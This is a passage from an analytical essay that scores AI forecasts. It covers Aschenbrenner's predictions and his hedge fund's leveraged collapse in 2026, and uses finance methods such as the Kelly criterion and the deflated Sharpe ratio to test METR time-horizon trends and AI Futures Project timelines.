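| Nvidia's revenue exceeds $200 billion | 2025 | About right; data-centre sales alone reached a $205 billion annual rate by October |
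| OpenAI's run rate reaches about $10 billion | Early 2025 | A few months late; $8 billion in May and $13 billion in August |
| One big technology company has a $100 billion run rate from AI | Mid-2026 | Probably missed; OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $105 billion in August |
| Models master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions | Next generation or two | Correct; the best score rose from about 60% to 94% |
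| AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | 2027 | Open |
| Largest cluster needs 10 gigawatts | 2028 | Open |
| Largest cluster costs over $1 trillion and needs 100 gigawatts | 2030 | Open |

Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents (81,000 / 0.07). If companies added 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as You's growth trend suggests, and ran them at the power efficiency of Meta's site in Aiken, the chips would need 22 gigawatts. That is 4.5% of the roughly 485 gigawatts that American power plants produce on average.

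Aschenbrenner forecast hardware and spending best, though his figure for total spending in 2026 was too low. His Nvidia forecast was a variant perception in Steinhardt's sense, because he thought most sell-side analysts expected only $120 billion to $130 billion for 2025. AI revenue has grown more slowly than he expected. He assumed it would keep doubling every six months, or quadrupling each year, but OpenAI's revenue run rate grew about 3.2-fold a year until this autumn.

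His later figures look more accurate for computing than for power. Extending Epoch AI's trends for the largest single site gives roughly 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, close to his 10 million, but only about 5 gigawatts. He assumed that each H100-equivalent would keep needing about a kilowatt, but newer chips need less. A large site also doesn't guarantee a large training run. If the AI Futures Project is right that the largest run hardly grew in 2025, growth in training runs is behind his forecast.

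*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of the essay and the source of the GPQA results, finds that most of his technical predictions had held up by May 2026, but most of his political ones had not. For example, he expected the US government to take over the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028 and to tighten export controls on chips, but the government has loosened those controls. According to the scorecard, a careful reader of industry research could have worked out most of the technical predictions, so share prices may already have reflected some of them.

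### Two years of gains

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* that Aschenbrenner started with roughly $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The fund bought shares in companies that supply the AI boom, such as data-centre operators, memory makers and power companies. It also shorted companies that might fall behind, borrowing their shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

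The journalist Sharon Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reported that the fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. By October it managed more than $1.5 billion. Some observers already wondered how much of this success was luck. In early 2025 the fund disclosed about $459 million of Intel call options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Intel's shares rose that summer after the US government and then Nvidia invested in the company, and neither investment follows from a forecast of AI progress.

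A trade from January 2025 is better evidence of skill. Aschenbrenner and his research director, Carl Shulman, already knew DeepSeek's work when its new model set off a fall in technology shares. They judged the fall an overreaction and bought. This account comes from Graham Duncan, who isn't neutral because he invests in the fund and advises it.

Large American investors must disclose their US-listed shares and options every quarter, but not their short sales. The fund's filing for the end of March 2026 listed $13.7 billion in positions, including $8.46 billion in bets against chipmakers, according to Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure* (2026). These bets were presumably put options, which gain value when a share falls. Filings report options at the value of the shares they cover, so the fund may have paid far less than $8.46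 billion for them.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June that the fund had gained about 270% after fees in the first five months of 2026 and more than 1,000% since its launch, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion* (2026).

### The margin calls of July 2026

Much of that gain came from leverage, the value of a fund's holdings divided by its own capital. At leverage *L*, a 1% fall in the holdings costs the fund *L*% of its capital. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Journal report that Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. That is leverage of 4 to 5, so a 20% to 25% fall in the holdings would wipe out the fund's capital. The fund also used options to magnify its returns, according to another Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *How 'Situational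 Awareness' Hedge Fund Dropped 67% in AI Stock Rout*.

Leverage rises by itself when prices fall. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own and borrows $300 to hold $400 of shares.

| Fall in share prices | Value of shares | Fund's capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400 | $100 | 4 |
| 10% | $360 | $60 | 6 |
| 20% | $320 | $20 | 16 |
| 25% | $300 | $0 | – |

After a 10% fall, the fund has to sell $120 of shares, a third of its holdings, to bring its leverage back to 4. Lenders enforce this through margin calls, which are demands for more collateral. If the fund is large, its own sales push prices down further and trigger the next margin call.

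In July, investors grew anxious about spending on AI without clear returns, and shares in some memory companies fell by 30%. The fund's short positions didn't protect it. Software shares it had bet against, such as Adobe's, rose while its AI shares fell, as BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) describes. The wider market stayed near its record high. On 24 July, Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors that the fall was a buying opportunity (AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026)).

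According to the Journal, rival traders worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and sold it short, betting that his lenders would force him to sell. He tried to raise cash by selling $3.5 billion of the fund's stake in Anthropic, but that deal fell through. Before the market opened on 30 July, Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought most of the public portfolio at more than 10% below market prices, and Aschenbrenner used the money to repay his lenders.

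In a letter to investors seen by Reuters, Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run and said he had removed all leverage (Sen and Saini, 2026). The fund had lost 67% in July. At four times leverage, a fall of only about 17% in the average holding, including the discount to Citadel, would produce that loss.

Part of the fall in prices probably reflected the forced selling rather than any news about AI. Sosnick (2026) observed in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* that shares rallied once Citadel had taken over the positions. Within weeks Citadel had shed more than 80% of the portfolio's risk at a large profit, according to Opalesque's *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio, gathering huge profits* (2026). The US Securities and Exchange Commission later subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading. Fortune (2026) notes that such an inquiry need not lead to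 action.

### Up 88.5% after losing 65%

The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to an investor letter that the Journal reviewed and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) summarises. Both figures can be true because the fund had gained so much before July. If *x* is what $100 had grown to by mid-year, then

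*x* × 0.35 = $188.50, so *x* = $539,

which is a gain of 439%. SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026) quotes the same 439% from an earlier investor letter. With the other reported returns, this gives the fund's path through the year.

| Date in 2026 | Value of $100 invested on 1 January | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of May | $370 | +270% |
| End of June | $539 | +46% |
| End of July | $180 | −67% |
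| End of September | $188.50 | +5% |

Only people who invested at the start of the year made 88.5%. By September, someone who joined at the end of May had lost 49%, and someone who joined a month later had lost 65% and would need a gain of 186% to break even. The trading firm Jane Street, an investor in the fund, said July had left its stake flat for the year (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Jane Street may have added money after prices had risen.

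The fund's size is less certain than its returns. CNBC reported a peak of $45 billion, while the Financial Times reported a size of more than $20 billion. If nobody added or withdrew money in July, the $10 billion left after a 67% loss implies that the fund held about $30 billion at the start of the month.

None of these returns include October, when AI shares fell sharply again. By then, Aschenbrenner had resumed buying public shares. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, citing CNBC, lists the holdings in his filing for 30 September. The largest was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing, and its shares fell 58% in October. If the fund kept the whole stake, it lost about $255 million, or 2.5% of $10 billion. The filing also included options on companies such as Nebius, whose shares fell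 35%. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it still held any of these positions in October.

Anthropic matters more to the fund now. The Financial Times estimated the stake at $5 billion, around half of the fund, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November, and a week later they traded as low as $73.85. The same article reports that Aschenbrenner is talking to banks about borrowing again, although he told investors in the autumn that the fund would never again risk its survival.

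### Correct forecasts that lose money

Aschenbrenner's fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, even though demand for what the fund's companies sell was growing about as fast as he could have hoped. The four largest hyperscalers spent 84% more that quarter than a year earlier.

One reason this can happen is that a share price already reflects a forecast. For the invented chipmaker, the consensus is 1 million AI chips, but the share price of $240 implies sales of 1.16 million. Suppose an analyst correctly predicts 1.1 million, which is closer than any published estimate. Earnings are $11.25 a share, well above the consensus of $10, but at 20 times earnings the share is now worth $225, so an analyst who bought at $240 has lost 6%.

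Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AI was "not even close to fully priced in", and the gains that followed suggest he was right at the time. But the forecast becomes less valuable as other investors adopt it. By July 2026 many funds owned the same shares, and when a share's owners have all borrowed to invest, its price can fall steeply without any bad news about the company.

Timing is the other reason, and leverage makes it much more important. An investor without debt who owns a share that falls 30% and then triples makes 110%. An investor with leverage of 4 loses everything once the share has fallen 25%, and misses the later rise. Stanciuc concludes that poor risk management brought down the fund, but that its thesis may well be correct. That seems a fair judgement on AI. For someone choosing a fund manager, though, the size of the bet is part of the forecast, because it depends on how likely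 the manager thinks a large fall is.

An investor can also profit from a wrong forecast. Even if AI turns out to be much less useful than Aschenbrenner expects, shares in data-centre suppliers could have made him a lot of money while companies were building the centres. An investor who sold in June 2026 would have kept that money however AI progresses in 2027.

### How much to bet

John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much of their money a gambler with an edge should stake. If the probability of winning is *p* and a winning bet pays *b* dollars for each dollar staked, the share to bet is

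*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

This makes wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. At even odds (*b* = 1) it simplifies to 2*p* − 1, so someone with a 60% chance of winning should bet 20% of their money each time.

The rule is dangerous for overconfident forecasters. In the table, the true chance is always 60%, but each forecaster applies the rule to their own estimate of it. They all win 12 of 20 bets, the expected number.

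| Believed chance of winning | Share bet each time | Left from $100 after 20 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | $135 |
| 60% | 20% | $150 |
| 70% | 40% | $95 |
| 80% | 60% | $18 |
| 90% | 80% | $0.30 |

The forecaster who puts the probability at 80% has an edge and picks the right side most of the time, but still loses 82% of their money. Underconfidence costs much less, so many investors who use the rule bet only half of what it recommends. This keeps about three quarters of the growth they would get from the full bet when their estimates are right.

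For a portfolio of shares, the rule gives a level of leverage:

*L* = *μ* / *σ*²,

where *μ* is the expected yearly return above the interest rate and *σ* is the yearly volatility. Suppose AI shares have a volatility of 40%, which is only an illustration. Then leverage of 4 is right for someone who expects them to beat the interest rate by 4 × 0.4², or 64% a year. If the true figure is 20%, the best leverage is 1.25. Compound growth above the interest rate is roughly *Lμ* − *L*²*σ*²/2, which comes to 0.125 at leverage of 1.25 and −0.48 at leverage of 4. The cautious investor typically gains 13% a year and the confident one loses 38%, with the same shares and a forecast that is correct about the direction.

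Even this formula understates the harm of high leverage, because it assumes that investors can adjust their positions smoothly. Aschenbrenner had to sell everything at once, at a discount.

### What two years of returns can prove

An investor's Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the volatility of returns. It leads to a simple test for luck. The t-statistic, which measures how many standard errors the average return is above zero, is roughly

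*t* = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years).

By convention, researchers want a *t* of at least 2. A fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is respectable, needs 16 years to reach that threshold, since 0.5 × √16 = 2. With a ratio of 1 it needs four years, and with a ratio of 2 it needs one.

Situational Awareness doesn't publish monthly returns, but the reported totals put a rough upper limit on its *t*. Together, they imply that an investor who joined at the launch in July 2024 had about 5.6 times their money by the end of September 2026. Spreading each reported gain evenly over its months makes the record look as steady as possible. If returns are measured in logarithms, so that doubling and halving cancel out, *t* is then at most about 1.3. Ordinary percentages give about 2.4, because a 67% loss then counts as only somewhat larger than a 46% gain, although reversing that loss takes a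 gain of about 200%.

So a fund can multiply its investors' money more than fivefold in just over two years and still provide only ambiguous evidence of skill. The test also checks only whether the returns were above the interest rate. Someone with no special insight who bought AI shares with borrowed money in 2024 would also have done very well, so a fairer test would subtract the return on a leveraged basket of AI shares, which would probably lower *t*. As with managers' winning streaks, the fund's fame is a reason to discount its record, since about 23 in 1,000 managers with no skill will reach a *t* of 2 by luck, and those managers are more likely to become famous.

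### One thesis, many holdings

The economist Richard Grinold described in 1989 how investment performance depends on both skill and the number of chances to use it. His "fundamental law of active management" is

*IR* = *IC* × √*N*.

*IR* is the information ratio, a version of the Sharpe ratio that measures returns relative to a benchmark. *IC* is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the outcomes, and *N* is the number of independent bets in a year. A manager with an *IC* of 0.05 who makes 400 independent bets a year has an information ratio of 1, which a manager who makes one bet a year could match only with perfect forecasts.

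The holdings of Situational Awareness were far from independent. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, describes them as expressions of one idea, that power and computing capacity are the bottlenecks in AI. If the fund had 30 positions with an average correlation of 0.8, the formula used earlier for analysts' errors would make them equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent bets. With a generous *IC* of 0.3, the results would be very different from those of 30 independent bets.

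| | Independent bets a year | Information ratio | Years to reach *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 unrelated positions | 30 | 1.64 | 1.5 |
| 30 positions with a correlation of 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 36 |

Short positions normally add independent bets or cancel risks, but the fund's bets against software companies relied on the same view of AI as its other positions and lost money at the same time. Its bets against chipmakers in March may have been more independent. The calculation also assumes new bets every year, but a thesis about AI in 2027 has only one outcome.

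The essay's individual predictions are somewhat better evidence of forecasting ability than the fund's returns. Leverage doesn't distort the predictions, and they cover different quantities, some of which Aschenbrenner got wrong. They still depend heavily on one trend in spending, so ten correct predictions shouldn't count as ten independent successes.

His autumn letter also predicts that the leading AI laboratories will end 2027 with a combined run rate above $1 trillion, BigGo Finance reports. The latest combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic is about $118 billion, after roughly quadrupling so far in 2026. It would have to grow about 8.5-fold in 13 months to reach $1 trillion, unless other laboratories, which he may also be counting, supply a large part of the difference.

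## Testing AI timelines the way trading strategies are tested

A fund's returns are harder to test for luck when there are many records instead of one, as there usually are at quantitative funds, which trade by statistical rules. Their researchers can try thousands of rules on the same past prices, and some will look profitable by chance. Choosing a rule that fits the accidents of past data and then fails on new data is called overfitting. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities, can be overfitted too, because they come from fitting curves to past data.

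### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

Suppose a fund tries 100 independent trading rules on four years of prices, and none of them is any good. Every rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but four years of returns measure it with a standard error of about 1/√4, or 0.5. The measured ratios therefore scatter around zero, and the fund picks the highest. If *N* rules have measured ratios with a standard deviation of *s*, the expected highest is roughly

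*S*₀ = *s* × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*eN*))],

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and *e* is about 2.718. For 100 rules the part in brackets is 2.53, so the best worthless rule should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.27. That gives a *t* of 2.5, which passes the usual test.

| Worthless rules tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio over four years |
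|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, compares a rule with *S*₀ instead of with zero:

DSR = Φ[(*S* − *S*₀) × √(*n* − 1) / √(1 − *γ*₃*S* + (*γ*₄ − 1)*S*²/4)].

*S* is the rule's Sharpe ratio per period, *S*₀ is measured over the same period, and *n* is the number of periods. The denominator adjusts for lopsided returns (*γ*₃, the skewness) and frequent extreme ones (*γ*₄, the kurtosis), and is close to 1 for well-behaved daily returns. If the best of the 100 rules has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5, an ordinary test gives a *t* of 3, which a single worthless rule would reach only about once in 740 tries. The deflated ratio is Φ(0.47), or 68%, far short of the usual 95%. To reach 95%, the rule would need a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 2.1.

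The weak point is the estimate of *N*, the number of independent trials. A hundred versions of one rule with slightly different settings count as far fewer than 100 independent trials, and researchers forget the ideas they dropped early.

Walk-forward testing is a simpler safeguard. The researcher chooses a rule using data up to the end of 2020, say, and records how it would have done in 2021. They then refit it with the 2021 data, test it on 2022, and so on, so that every test uses data that wasn't used to fit the rule. But someone who tests 100 rules this way and keeps the best may still be choosing one that did well by chance.

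### METR's time horizons

The trend that AI forecasters extrapolate most is METR's time horizon. To estimate it, METR tests each AI model on software tasks and fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *b* sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of one hour and *b* = 1, a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

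METR's original data, from March 2025, showed the time horizon of leading models doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and measured 14 of the 33 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, although the models hadn't changed. The horizon still doubled every 196 days when measured since 2019, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

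Long tasks are the main difficulty. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake. The correction cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. By then, the best models could do nearly every task in the enlarged set (METR, February 2026 progress report).

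Outside researchers have found that the growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the longer tasks, a bias that remains untested.

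Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always require the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so the growth in their time horizons probably exaggerates their progress in those years. But horizons kept growing fast afterwards, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 113 days.

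Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest measurements, which involve much longer tasks, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

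### One set of measurements, three dates

The table starts from Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and extends METR's January trends. A 2,000-hour work year is 375 times as long as the model's 320-minute horizon, so reaching it would take 8.55 doublings.

| Models included | Doubling time | Reaches a work week (40 hours) | Reaches a work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | June 2027 | June 2030 |
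| Since 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 | December 2027 |

Changing the starting year moves the work-year date by two and a half years. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found the previous August that doubling times also varied with the period measured, from about 210 days over the long run to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A forecaster who tries several windows and reports the one with the most striking date is doing what the fund did with its 100 rules.

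Enough time has passed since March 2025 for a walk-forward test. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. The table starts from 56 minutes, METR's first estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025.

| Date | No-change forecast | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
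|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.9 hours | 2.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| November 2026 | 0.9 hours | 7.5 hours | 36 hours | about 40 hours |

The four-month trend was within about 10% both times. Some of that accuracy is luck, because four months is the middle of METR's range, and the ends of the range give 17 and 119 hours for November 2026. The last measurement is also a round number from a different set of tasks. Still, the seven-month trend used more data and was too low by a factor of five. A longer window gives a steadier estimate only if the growth rate stays constant.

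On 14 January 2026, Cotra, whose probabilities Chow and colleagues used in their interest-rate model, forecast the best AI time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best horizon at the time of the forecast was about five hours and that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Against the November figure of about 40 hours, which was at her 80th percentile, her median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of eight.

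### Six ways to predict an agent's score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six forecasting methods. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. Two methods predict a benchmark score directly from that input. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve, which stops any forecast from passing 100%. The general measure is either an Elo rating, which comes from people choosing between two models' answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks.

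They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

| General measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
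| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues made their real forecasts from release dates and Elo ratings, because developers no longer publish how much computing they use and almost every leading model has an Elo rating. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would fix 87% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with only a simple set of tools would fix 54%. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high, less than the typical error in the backtest. The forecasters had expected to be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

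That is a good result for a forecast made ten months ahead, but the backtest provides little evidence about longer periods. Some of its test windows lasted only two months, and it used question-answering and maths benchmarks, whereas the forecasts were about agents. With so few leading models in each window, the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be noise. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, the method forecast parity with human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

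### A timeline that moved without much new evidence

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, builds on METR's trend with a much more detailed model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) first estimates the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff, and then estimates when AI will reach it. The second estimate allows for slower growth in computing, AI systems that speed up research, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

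The group's April 2025 model, using the median value for each assumption, predicted that a "superhuman coder" would arrive in January 2027. The December model predicted December 2031. The group breaks down the roughly five-year difference as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
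| Slower growth in computing and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments also need computing | about 1 year |

If the old model's time horizons grow at a constant rate, its date is September 2028 and the gap shrinks to just over three years. The group says improving the model changed its views more than new evidence did. The old version contained a bug and, without the group realising it, assumed that software research never gets harder.

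The remaining choices affect the forecast as much as the corrected ones. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, the model forecasts that coding will be automated in 2029 if doublings get easier and in 2034 if they don't. A steady four-month doubling time gives 2030. Past data can't show which assumption is right, because the curves diverge mostly in the future.

The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), instead moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because of new data, including METR's faster trend. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought full automation required from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone makes the date about six months earlier.

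Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their timelines again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. They calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

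One of the group's new estimates, February 2027, uses only the old model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold figure. Selecting simulations this way is normal if the model is sound, but these came from the extreme end of a model that had just made a bad prediction, and the group was still working out why. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but they rely on much of the same evidence.

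The fairest way to test the AI Futures Project is against its fixed predictions. In July 2026, it added a preliminary update that put progress at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from 65% in February. Its November estimate puts the AI-driven speed-up alone five months ahead of the scenario.

### One trader's audit

Kacper Saks, an engineer in Warsaw who builds automated trading systems, argues in his self-published book *The Validation Crisis* (2026) that AI forecasters make mistakes that quantitative funds have learned to catch. In the foreword, he describes six or seven of his own strategies that looked spectacular in backtests but failed under proper testing. He then audits five well-known forecasts, including Aschenbrenner's essay and METR's trend.

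Saks's main complaint is that forecasters fit a curve and report an interval around it without allowing for the other curves they could have fitted. For example, Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI could take over cognitive work has about 70 parameters. Seventy parameters make 2,415 possible pairs, but the published sensitivity analysis changed only one parameter at a time. Saks also objects that Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2052 to about 2040 within two years without setting a rule in advance for how evidence should change it. The same objection applies to the AI Futures Project, although changing a forecast is better than defending a bad one.

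Saks adapts the deflated Sharpe ratio into a method for widening a forecast's interval. Before calculating anything, he predicted that the method would widen one landmark forecast's interval by a factor of at least 2.3. The factor for Aschenbrenner's forecast was 1.285, which would widen a four-year interval to about five years. Saks prominently reports this as a failed prediction and blames his own overconfidence rather than the method.

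Saks's general argument is sound, but his correction factor of 1.285 is hard to interpret. It depends on how many versions a forecaster tried, and Saks admits that forecasters rarely publish this. It also assumes independent observations from an unchanging process, and AI progress doesn't fit that description. The correction is also small compared with other errors in this field. For example, an interval one year wider wouldn't have covered the AI Futures Project's five-year revision.

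### How quickly the errors grow

A better guide to the width of an interval comes from the record of other technologies. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and Lafond studied cost trends for 53 technologies and repeatedly forecast each one from its own earlier data. They treated progress as a steady exponential trend with random shocks that never reverse. If the yearly shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is about

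*σ*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *σ* is the size of a typical yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of years of data. The first term, *τ*, is there because each future year adds its own shock. The second reflects uncertainty about the trend's slope, and it grows with the square of *τ* because a wrong slope takes the forecast further off course every year. Once the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back, the slope is the larger problem.

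METR's trend had about six years of data in November 2025. Purely as an illustration, a typical shock might be 0.7 doublings a year. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side.

| Years ahead | Standard deviation, in doublings | 95% interval for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.8 times lower to 2.8 times higher |
| 2 | 1.14 | 4.7 times lower to 4.7 times higher |
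| 5 | 2.12 | 18 times lower to 18 times higher |

At 196 days per doubling, the central date for reaching a work-year horizon was June 2030. The formula gives a 95% interval from about the end of 2028 to the middle of 2033, which would be wider if it included the uncertainty from estimating *σ* with six years of data. The horizon rose to about 40 hours in the following year, one doubling more than the trend predicted but well within the interval.

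But the trend since 2024 gives December 2027 for the same milestone, which is outside the interval. The formula assumes the slope is constant, so it accounts for error in estimating the slope but not for a change in it.

### Does knowing the cause make a trend safer?

AI forecasters can reply that their trends differ from patterns mined from prices. Price patterns often have no cause, and real ones tend to disappear once enough people trade on them. AI systems improve because companies buy more chips, find better algorithms and train models for longer, and believing in the trend doesn't stop it. This is a good answer to the charge of pure overfitting, and METR's trend has kept rising in the 20 months since publication.

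But knowing the cause doesn't show how strong it will be next year. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR estimated its horizon at the time as 2.3 hours. In December Kokotajlo argued that progress would slow because companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning once it takes most of their training compute. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

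Reasoning from causes is more useful for abilities that AI doesn't have yet, because there is no trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points to a 2016 list of what AI could do that didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. He suggests estimating how much computing it would take to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Suppose the answer is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between what people had already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵. A thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 would then cover 3 of the 15 powers of ten, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by that date. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing. The result depends almost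 entirely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely.

A known cause can also change the trend itself, and the most important candidate is AI that does AI research. METR estimates a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

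Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. METR's tests also suggest AI is weaker at the parts of research that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

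Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence strongly supports an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately supports the idea that progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing for experiments rules out the view that such a shortage would stop AI from speeding up research at all, though it could still become a limit later.

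This kind of acceleration is particularly hard to detect early from past data. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The first three doublings would take 8.8 months, instead of 10.8 at a steady pace. After 8.8 months, the accelerating horizon would be only 1.5 times as long as the steady one, a smaller difference than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model. But the doubling times add up to 3.6 / (1 − 0.8), or 18 months, so the accelerating curve would reach infinity by then, while the steady one would have risen 32-fold.

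## The scored record of forecasts about AI

Besides extending trend lines, researchers have asked large groups of people to make predictions about AI and checked them later. Three of these exercises have produced results: a tournament in 2022, a survey about 2025, and an expert panel that began in June 2025. A method borrowed from finance is worth using for AI only if it can do better than these forecasters.

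### The tournament of 2022

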